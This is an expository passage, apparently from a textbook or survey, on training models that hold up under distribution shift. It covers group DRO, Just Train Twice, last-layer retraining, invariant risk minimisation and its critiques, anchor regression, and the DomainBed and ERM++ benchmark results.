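With standard settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA. As with importance weighting, the trouble was that large networks fit their training data almost perfectly. The blond men's training loss was already close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. The failure appeared only on new images. Large networks can memorise a small group without learning anything that carries over to its other members. (On Waterbirds group DRO did gain 17 points with standard settings, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly there.)

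A regularisation penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one prevents the network from memorising all its training data, so it must misclassify some examples. On Waterbirds, ordinary training with this penalty lost accuracy on the smallest groups and classified only 35.7% of its worst group's training images correctly. Group DRO classified 97.5% of its worst group's training images correctly, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test images. Strong regularisation, meaning any restriction that stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly, therefore helps group DRO but makes ordinary training worse for small groups.

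Accuracy still falls more between training and test for small groups than for large ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, it fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

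After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9% on the worst groups of the two datasets, compared with 88.0% and 83.3% for fixed weights that balanced the groups. Much of the benefit on these datasets therefore comes simply from balancing the groups. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence contradicts another, fixed weights did worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

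### Training with few group labels

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, so Just Train Twice, a method by Liu and colleagues, looks automatically for the examples that ordinary training handles poorly. It trains an ordinary model for a limited time, collects the training examples that this model misclassifies, and trains a second model on data that repeat those examples many times. On Waterbirds, the misclassified examples included 87.5% of the worst group. That group made up 19.1% of the misclassified examples but only 1.2% of the training data.

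CVaR also emphasises examples with high losses, but it keeps changing which ones, and this appears to hurt performance. When Liu and colleagues updated the set of emphasised examples every 10 passes through the data instead of keeping it fixed, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 77.1%.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that ordinary networks often learn the right feature but give it too little weight. One trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the backgrounds of the test images were replaced with plain grey. The method therefore keeps the layers that compute features and replaces only the last layer, which combines them into a prediction. The new last layer is trained on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

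| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds, average / worst group | CelebA, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation data | 97.3% / 72.6% | 95.6% / 47.2% |
| CVaR | Validation data | 96.0% / 75.9% | 82.5% / 64.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 93.3% / 86.7% | 88.0% / 81.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data, also used for training | 94.2% / 92.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% |
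| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% |

Across these two datasets and two language tasks, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. Last-layer retraining roughly matched group DRO on three of the four and scored 3 points lower on MultiNLI.

All five methods in the table used group labels to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ordinary training in the table. But few labels may be enough, since the method still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation images.

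Last-layer retraining fails if the earlier layers haven't kept the right feature. This happened in an artificial task where a very simple spurious feature predicted the label perfectly and the right feature was much harder to learn. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. Using features from every layer improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) came close to the original method's results with no group labels for training and with class labels for under 3% of the held-out data.

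### Implausible worst cases

Eastwood and colleagues objected that worst-case rules guard against domains that hardly ever occur, and the same objection applies to DRO. In *Tackling Distribution Shift through Pessimism, Adaptation, and Anticipation*, Finn calls transport and CVaR sets too pessimistic, and notes that group sets avoid this only by requiring detailed knowledge during training.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, propose describing the plausible changes directly. In their example, a model diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. The order is itself evidence of disease, so a new testing policy can mislead the model. A set that allows subpopulations as small as 20% can include a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. A parametric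 set instead limits how far the testing policy can move:

$$P_\delta(\text{test}\mid a,y)=\sigma\big(\eta(a,y)+\delta_y\big),\qquad|\delta_y|\le\lambda$$

Here $\eta(a,y)$ is the log-odds in the training data that a patient of age $a$ and disease status $y$ gets a test, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. Everything else about the patients stays the same. If doctors in the training data tested 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, the set with $\lambda=0.5$ covers hospitals that test between 71% and 87% of the sick and between 13% and 29% of the healthy.

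Thams and colleagues use the set to evaluate a finished model, not to train one. They can estimate its loss under any $\delta$ by reweighting the training data, but large weights make the estimate noisy and the worst $\delta$ is hard to find. For small shifts, they approximate the loss by a quadratic function of $\delta$, and existing algorithms can find the maximum of that function efficiently. In a test on a classifier that infers gender from photographs, the approximation found more damaging shifts than reweighting did, in much less time. The developer still has to know which part of the process might change, and by how much.

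### How large the set should be

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* analyses the size of a transport set. It bounds how much worse a trained model does on $Q$ than the best possible model there. Let $d$ be the transport distance between the training distribution $P$ and $Q$, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as an example moves. Leaving aside sampling error and a term common to both methods, the bound is $Ld$ for ordinary training. For DRO with radius $r$ it is

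$$L\max(0,\,d-r)+\Lambda_r$$

The first term is the part of the shift that the set doesn't cover. The second, $\Lambda_r$, is the penalty for caution, defined as the most the loss of the best model for $P$ can rise within distance $r$ of $P$. Since $\Lambda_r$ is at most $Lr$, the robust bound is no higher than the ordinary one as long as the radius doesn't exceed the actual shift. Increasing the radius beyond that can only increase the penalty.

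A lower bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss, however. In one of the paper's examples, DRO and ordinary training lead to the same decision for every radius below 1. In a simulation of stock ordering with two products, DRO ordered more of the product whose shortages cost more. This helped when demand rose mainly for that product. When demand rose mainly for the other one, DRO did increasingly worse than ordinary training as the radius grew far beyond the real shift. In a simulation with ten shops and rising demand, DRO generally cost less than ordinary training when its radius was smaller than the real shift. When the radius was too large and advance orders were cheap, DRO overstocked and cost substantially more. These problems are far simpler than image classification, but they suggest that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size.

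Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, choose the set's size, or radius, from data. Their method trains a network's last layer for the worst case while adjusting the radius and the earlier layers to reduce the worst group's loss on validation data. This avoids training a separate model for every candidate radius. But the chosen radius suits the shifts in the validation data, which may not include the shift that occurs in use.

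### Shifts outside the set

Group DRO accounts for changes in the proportions of the groups but not for changes within them. If most of the 56 waterbirds on land stood in forests, good accuracy on that group would be weak evidence of good accuracy on waterbirds in a desert. Jo and colleagues report that dividing a minority group differently between training and test is enough to make existing methods fail.

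Jo and colleagues respond by also letting each group's distribution move, by a transport distance of up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. A group of 56 images can therefore move ten times as far as a group of 5,600, because a small sample represents its group less reliably. During training, the method shifts each example's features in the direction that increases the loss. Jo and colleagues report strong results on the redivided datasets. This larger set of distributions still excludes any group that differs greatly from all the training groups.

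### Wrong labels

Mislabelled examples can be mistaken for hard ones, because a good model's predictions differ from their labels. If 1% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, that would be 48 images, almost as many as there are of waterbirds on land. An accurate first model would misclassify most of them, and Just Train Twice would then repeat them as often as the examples it is meant to find. CVaR has the same weakness, and with $\alpha$ at 1% it could put all its weight on the mislabelled images.

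An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. When they replaced each Waterbirds image that a model had got wrong with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The benefit came from the mix of groups, so a developer who can identify the groups doesn't need to emphasise those particular images. Last-layer retraining is another option, because its balanced set is small enough for people to check by hand.

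Group DRO averages the loss within each group, so a single wrong label matters less, but it is vulnerable if one group's labels are much worse than the others'. When 20% of a group's labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier appears to err on 20% of that group. The objective then treats a 5% error rate on the other groups the same as a 19% one. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss from each group's loss would fix this, if the developer could estimate it.

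### A comparison across US states

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, so evidence from naturally occurring shifts is valuable. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) suggested combining losses such as group DRO's with better network architectures. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), Kim, Jo and Chae did something similar with TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts a table's missing labels from labelled rows. They clustered TabPFN's internal representations of the rows within each class, treated the clusters as groups, and used group DRO to adjust 0.016% of the model's parameters. A second version considers mixtures of TabPFN's predictions from different subsets of the training data.

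On five standard datasets, the first version raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6%. Each group combines an attribute with a label, so some of this gain may come from handling rare labels better. Liu and colleagues found that balancing the labels was enough to match group DRO on one of their language tasks. Results for predicting income from US census data were more mixed. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

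| Training state → test state | TabPFN | With group DRO | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona → Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| Michigan → Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Massachusetts → Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| Arizona → Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Michigan → Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| Massachusetts → Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |

Robust training helped in all four cases where TabPFN's worst group scored below 64%, and hurt in the two cases where it scored above 71%, both with models trained on Massachusetts data. The method reduces the worst loss over clusters it finds automatically, which may not match the groups the developer cares about. A developer in Massachusetts could find out that the ordinary model was better by testing both models on a small validation set with real group labels.

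## Learning relationships that hold in every environment

Training for the worst case reweights parts of the training data, but under any weighting the model can still rely on a feature that helps in every training domain and fails elsewhere. Another family of methods compares the training domains, which this literature calls environments, to look for relationships that hold in all of them.

### Why causes predict reliably

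Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with three equations:

$$X_1=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+\mathcal N(0,1)$$

For example, $X_1$ could be a patient's exposure to a pollutant, $Y$ the severity of the disease it causes, and $X_2$ a blood reading that rises with severity. The best rule for predicting $Y$ from both inputs gives exposure a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and the blood reading a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, so the rule changes when $\sigma^2$ differs between environments. The best rule that uses exposure alone gives it a weight of 1 in every environment, because the equation that produces the disease never changes.

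Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Minimising the error in the worse of the two gives a rule that puts a weight of 0.95 on the blood reading. In the first environment, this rule's mean squared error is 0.9, compared with 10 for the exposure rule. But if a new laboratory machine raises the variance of the reading's noise from 1 to 100, the error of the rule that uses the reading rises to 91, while the exposure rule's stays at 10. A predictor built on the label's direct causes keeps working however much the rest of the system changes, provided that the mechanism producing the label stays the same.

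### Invariant causal prediction

Usually nobody tells the developer which inputs are causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, find them by looking for sets of inputs whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment. For linear models, the procedure is:

1. For each subset of the inputs, fit a regression and test whether its coefficients and the distribution of its errors are the same in all environments.
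2. Reject the subsets that fail the test.
3. Return the inputs that appear in every remaining subset.

The table applies this to a variant of the disease example in which the noise in $Y$ always has variance 1. Exposure and the reading's noise each have variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second.

| Inputs used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 2 | Error variance 5 | Rejected |
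| Exposure | Weight 1, error variance 1 | Weight 1, error variance 1 | Kept |
| Blood reading | Weight 0.67 | Weight 0.56 | Rejected |
| Both | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Rejected |

If the test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every input returned is a true cause. This is because the true set of causes passes the test with at least that probability, and the procedure returns only inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

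The procedure isn't guaranteed to find all the causes. With a single environment, even the empty subset passes, so the procedure returns nothing. The same happens in this example if only the reading's noise varies, because the severity of the disease then has the same distribution in both environments. The method also assumes that nothing interferes with the mechanism that produces the label, and its main form assumes that no hidden variable influences the label. It also has to search the subsets of the inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. This search is infeasible for images, and a single pixel isn't a plausible cause of the label.

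### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a version for neural networks, which have to construct the relevant variables from raw inputs. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one classifier $w$ on top of it is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

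For common losses, this means that the average label given a value of $\Phi$ is the same in all environments where that value occurs. The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version replaces it with a penalty on the whole predictor $f$:

$$\min_f\;\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{ds}R_e(s f)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^2\right]$$

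The derivative is zero if making all of $f$'s outputs slightly larger or smaller wouldn't reduce the loss in that environment. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much invariance matters relative to accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, which they built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below 5, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% at test. This is the cow-and-camel problem with the digit as the shape and the colour as the background, but with two training environments to compare.

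If the labels and both clues are coded as $+1$ or $-1$ and the loss is half the squared error, a predictor that outputs $c$ times the colour has a derivative of $c(c-0.8)$ in the first environment and $c(c-0.6)$ in the second. Both are zero only when $c=0$, so the penalty applies to any such predictor that uses colour. A predictor that outputs $c$ times the digit clue has a derivative of $c(c-0.5)$ in both environments, so $c=0.5$ incurs no penalty.

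| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRM achieved most of the improvement that comes from hiding the colour from the model. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that IRM's settings were chosen using accuracy in the test environment, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. When they trained both methods with random settings, IRM still had a much lower test loss. However, selecting the model with the best training objective would have given notably worse test results than always outputting zero. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to another coloured version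 of the digits, with two ways of defining the environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either case, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly.

### Too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed IRM in a model with some stable features and $d_e$ unstable ones. When the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, the best solution to the IRM objective does not use the unstable ones if and only if the number of environments exceeds $d_e$.

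IRM can use features that change between environments if a combination of them is stable across the training environments. Suppose background and lighting both help to distinguish cows from camels. In one country, the background feature averages $+2$ for cows and $-2$ for camels, and the lighting feature averages $+1$ and $-1$. In a second country, these averages are swapped. All the noise has variance 1. The sum of the two features averages $+3$ for cows and $-3$ for camels in both countries, so the best weight on the sum is the same and it meets IRM's invariance condition. Adding the sum to the stable features also lowers the training error, so IRM's objective favours a predictor that uses it. In a third country where both features change sign, the sum indicates the wrong animal. Training data from a country where both features average $\pm2$ would have prevented this, because the sum would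 average $\pm4$ there and the best weight on it would be different.

Colored MNIST has two environments and only one unstable feature, but photographs probably have far more unstable features than there are environments available. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues also requires the number of environments to grow with the size of the problem. They acknowledged that this was pessimistic and found that two were often enough in practice. The kind of variation also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature looks invariant if it doesn't vary across the environments.

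### The gap between the objective and the penalty

The penalty can also allow predictors that the original objective rules out. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether this would happen, and Kamath and colleagues found an example by changing the numbers in Colored MNIST. In their version, the digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. The colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% at test. The table gives half the mean squared error, calculated for unlimited data.

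| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, strict penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The original objective requires the predictor to be right on average at each of its output values. The penalty sets only one condition per environment, on the overall scale of the outputs, and a predictor that uses colour can meet it by balancing errors on some images against errors on others. Adding environments doesn't prevent this, because the condition is linear in the colour's error rate, so a predictor that meets it at two error rates meets it at all of them. All three trained predictors give the same yes-or-no answers here, so the harm is misplaced confidence rather than extra mistakes. With neural networks on images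 coloured this way, IRM and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

When data are limited, random variation in the samples also makes it very likely that no useful predictor is exactly invariant, so a very large $\lambda$ pushes the model towards always predicting zero. The developer needs an intermediate value, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

### Nonlinear models

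In their most damaging result, which concerns flexible models such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that first checks whether an input's unstable features resemble those of some training environment. If they do, it uses only the stable features. Otherwise it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained model would. On the training data this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one, because the second case becomes exponentially rarer as the number of unstable features grows. With 100 unstable features, one version of the construction differs from the ideal on at most about four training examples in a million, so the difference barely affects the penalty.

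In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, nearly every input falls into the second case, and the model behaves like an ordinarily trained model, even though IRM was meant to help in such environments. If the unstable features also reverse strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%. Training data that covered the space of possible environments would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well with such data.

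The theorem establishes that the objective permits such a model. It doesn't establish that training a network would find it.

### Replies and repairs

Kamath and colleagues observe that Rosenfeld's construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that a model can recognise which one an input came from. They cite work by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues arguing that IRM can beat ordinary training only when the environments overlap substantially. The environments in Colored MNIST do overlap substantially, because red and green versions of every digit occur in all of them and only the proportions change. Kamath and colleagues also prove that, for the original objective, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors if there are finitely many possible inputs and the distributions vary smoothly enough (analytically) with some underlying parameter.

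Arjovsky and colleagues expected invariance to matter less when people label images by looking at them. In that case the input causes the label, so the relationship is often stable already and ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding. They expected invariance to matter more when the label comes from another source, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

A popular alternative, risk extrapolation, penalises differences between the environments' losses. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, call it more stable than IRM in practice. But equal losses don't imply a causal predictor. In the disease example, let $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ be the noise variances in the three equations. A rule with weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ has a mean squared error of

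$$(1-b_1-b_2)^2\sigma_1^2+(1-b_2)^2\sigma_Y^2+b_2^2\sigma_2^2$$

If only the blood reading's noise varies, the error is constant only when $b_2=0$, and the best rule with $b_2=0$ uses exposure. But in Arjovsky and colleagues' own environments, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ vary. The error is then constant only when $b_2=1$ and $b_1=0$, so the method relies entirely on the blood reading. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) works through every combination and finds that no rule has equal losses if $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ both vary. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extended their theorems to this method and several others.

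Recent theory explains why penalties with the same aim behave differently. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study a model that relies on a feature to the extent $\beta=w\theta$, the product of weights in two layers. Some penalties act on $w$ and others on the product. With strengths $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ respectively, training ends at

$$|\beta|=\frac{\max\left(0,\;|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\right)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}$$

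where $a$ is how well the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ is how much it varies between environments, $\mu$ is the usual penalty on large weights and $m$ is the curvature of the loss. Take $\mu=0.1$ and $m=1$, and compare a shortcut ($a=0.8$, $\gamma=1$) with a nearly stable feature ($a=0.5$, $\gamma=0.05$):

| Penalty | Reliance on shortcut | Reliance on stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40 |
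| On $w$, $\lambda_2=10$ | 0 | 0.26 |
| On the product, $\lambda_4=10$ | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The first kind removes the shortcut completely once $\lambda_2$ reaches 6.3 and keeps some of the stable feature until $\lambda_2$ reaches 48. The second kind shrinks the shortcut but never removes it completely. If the shortcut predicts the label so well that its threshold is higher than the stable feature's, any $\lambda_2$ large enough to remove the shortcut also removes the stable feature. Experiments with small networks supported these predictions. However, the theory takes $\gamma$ as given, and Wang, He and Cui note that, without further structural or causal assumptions, a finite number of training environments doesn't determine which combinations of features are unstable.

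*ProME* (2026) addresses data without environment labels. It infers the environments, then chooses between candidate models by how they perform after a repair to the classifier. Inferring environments carries a risk, because splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the relationship the developer wants to find, as Arjovsky and colleagues had already described. Peters and colleagues show that a split is safe if it uses a variable that the label doesn't influence, directly or indirectly.

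Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, still defends its central idea. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that language models should judge a statement by whether it holds up across relevant changes of environment, rather than by how probable the training text makes it. It also sketches how to test this while a model is in use. One of its arguments is that a model of the true process may fit the training data worse than a model of spurious correlations. In Colored MNIST, for example, a predictor that follows colour scores 85% in training, while the best invariant predictor scores 75%. But this doesn't answer Rosenfeld and colleagues' objection that the available environments may not reveal what is invariant.

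### Anchor regression

A predictor that ignores everything unstable is prepared for changes of any size, and most real changes are limited. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise for linear models. It uses an *anchor* $A$, a variable such as the hospital or the year that affects the system but that nothing in the system affects. With prediction error $r=Y-b^\top X$, the method minimises

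$$\mathbb E\big[(r-\mathbb E[r\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[r\mid A]^2\big]$$

If the anchor is the hospital, the second term penalises nonzero average errors at individual hospitals. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary regression. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches the causal one if the anchor affects the label only through the inputs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts in the directions the anchor moved the system during training, up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times the size seen in training. Minimising it is therefore a form of distributionally robust optimisation whose set of distributions comes from the observed differences between environments.

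In their example, a hidden variable $H$ affects both the input and the label:

$$X=A+H+\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad Y=X+2H+\mathcal N(0,1)$$

$A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ in training, and $H$ has variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, but ordinary regression finds 1.67, because a high $X$ also suggests a high $H$. In general the coefficient is $(\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$. At test, a fixed shift replaces $A$, and the mean squared errors are:

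| Size of shift | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient beats ordinary regression only when the shift is more than twice as large as in training, and anchor regression only when it is more than about 3.5 times as large. Anchor regression's guarantee doesn't cover directions in which the anchor never moved the system, the case Kostin and colleagues analysed.

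### When discarding a feature costs more than it saves

In Colored MNIST, the best invariant predictor is 10 points less accurate in training than one that follows the colour, but its accuracy doesn't fall when the colours are reversed. Suppose a developer thinks that the colour will probably be right 85% of the time at test, as it was on average in training, but that with probability $p$ it will be right only 10% of the time. Following the colour then has an expected accuracy of $85-75p$ per cent. Ignoring it gives 75%, which is better only if $p$ is above 13%. A developer who can't tolerate an accuracy of 10% might still ignore the colour at a lower probability. One who will receive unlabelled test data has a reason to keep using the colour, because those data may show how it relates to the label in the new domain.

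Predicting only from causes can also fail to protect against shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe a second example in which the shift affects the hidden variable instead of the input. There the causal coefficient did worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift, because it is designed for changes in the inputs. In medical diagnosis, symptoms are effects of the disease, so a rule restricted to causes would exclude most of the evidence.

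Some tasks have no relationship that holds in every environment. People disagree about whether a given sentence is offensive, and Zhu and colleagues treat each annotator as a domain in which the same text can have a different correct answer. An invariant predictor would have to ignore every sentence on which the annotators disagree, but a model that also receives information about the annotator, such as their age, can learn how the answers vary.

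## What benchmarks show about specialised methods and ordinary training

Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation both beat ordinary training on datasets that their inventors chose or built for the purpose. To find out whether such methods help on new domains in general, researchers usually hold out one domain of a dataset during training and test on it as a stand-in for the unknown test distribution. The results are good evidence only about future domains that differ from the training data in much the same way.

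### Choosing settings without test data

Every method has settings to choose, such as how long to train or how heavily to weight a penalty. In ordinary learning, a developer tries several and keeps whichever gives the best accuracy on held-out examples from the test distribution. A developer facing an unknown test distribution has no such examples. A researcher running a benchmark does have them, but using them to choose settings makes the hidden domain partly known, and the result then no longer applies to that developer. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings. They compare three rules:

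- *Training-domain validation* keeps the settings that do best on held-out examples from the training domains. It assumes that the test domain resembles them.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* leaves out each training domain in turn, finds the settings with the best average accuracy on the domain left out, and retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that training and test domains come from a common distribution.
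- *Test-domain validation* uses labelled examples from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as valid benchmarking, but they report it to show how much a better rule might gain.

### DomainBed

They applied all three rules in DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets and 14 methods, including ordinary training. They hid each domain in turn, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in all. Every model started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, except on two datasets of handwritten digits. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for six of the methods. One of these, CORAL, makes the features of different training domains have similar covariances.

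| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's leave-one-domain-out results, CORAL beat ordinary training by 1.8 points, although they conclude that no method won by more than one point under any model-selection rule. None of the improvements was statistically significant, and several methods did worse than ordinary training. On DomainNet, one of the larger datasets, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) scored 33.9% and group DRO 33.3%, compared with 40.9% for ordinary training.

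Colored MNIST, the dataset on which IRM first succeeded, shows how much the selection rule matters:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |
| Risk extrapolation | 51.8% | 36.9% | 67.0% |

These are averages over three experiments, each with a different one of the three colourings hidden. A model that ignored colour could score 75% in each. IRM and risk extrapolation came fairly close, but only when someone chose their settings using labels from the hidden domain. Training-domain validation fails because, when the domain with reversed colours is hidden, a model that follows colour beats any invariant one by at least 10 points on the training domains, so this method rejects the settings that make IRM work. Holding out one of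 the two training domains for validation doesn't help either, because it leaves only one to train on and no other to compare it with.

Even for ordinary training, test-domain validation raised average accuracy by about 2 points. Nearly all of this gain came from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras at different locations. Accuracy on the other five datasets changed little.

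DomainBed's design partly explains the small differences between methods. Most of the specialised methods become ordinary training when their penalty is set to zero, so a selection rule that doesn't favour the penalty can effectively switch it off. DomainBed is therefore stronger evidence that developers had no reliable way to choose settings for these methods than that the methods can't work.

Other choices made more difference than the method. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give the larger network as one reason their version of ordinary training matched the best published results, some of which came from smaller networks. They also doubt that the datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easier to label a few cartoons than to rely on a model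 trained on photographs.

### A stronger version of ordinary training

DomainBed's version of ordinary training is no longer the strongest baseline. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, improved it without adding any term that compares the training domains. They train until accuracy on held-out data from the training domains stops improving, then retrain with the held-out data included. They also start from better pretrained weights, train the new last layer for a few hundred steps before changing the rest of the network, and average the network's weights over the course of training. Several of these changes keep the network close to its pretrained state, so it retains more of what it learned before fine-tuning.

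The table shows average accuracy on five of DomainBed's datasets with a ResNet-50. MIRO encourages the network to preserve its pretrained features, and DIWA averages the weights of several networks.

| Starting point | Alone | With MIRO | With DIWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.2% | 65.9% | 68.0% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% | 69.4% | 69.3% |

DIWA added 3.8 points to ordinary training but only 0.4 to ERM++, a stronger baseline. Simpler methods evidently provide much of DIWA's benefit, so a method's gain over a weak baseline is a poor guide to its gain over a strong one.

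ERM++ has a small lead over the best earlier combination of methods, which averaged 68.1%. It was better on three datasets and worse on two, and without the final retraining on all the data it averaged 67.7%. The earlier methods could also be retrained on all the data. With a different type of network, a vision transformer, the average rose from 61.1% to 78.6%, but ERM++ used newer pretrained weights there, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of better tuning. ERM++ also borrows weight averaging from research on domain generalisation, so the line between ordinary training and specialised methods is less clear than it was in DomainBed.

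The hidden domain may also not be truly unknown if the network was pretrained. Teterwak and colleagues point out that the pretraining data may resemble the hidden domain more than the training domains do. For example, a network might be pretrained on photographs, fine-tuned on sketches, and then tested on photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that the standard protocol still risks leaking information about the test domain, even though DomainBed was meant to prevent this.

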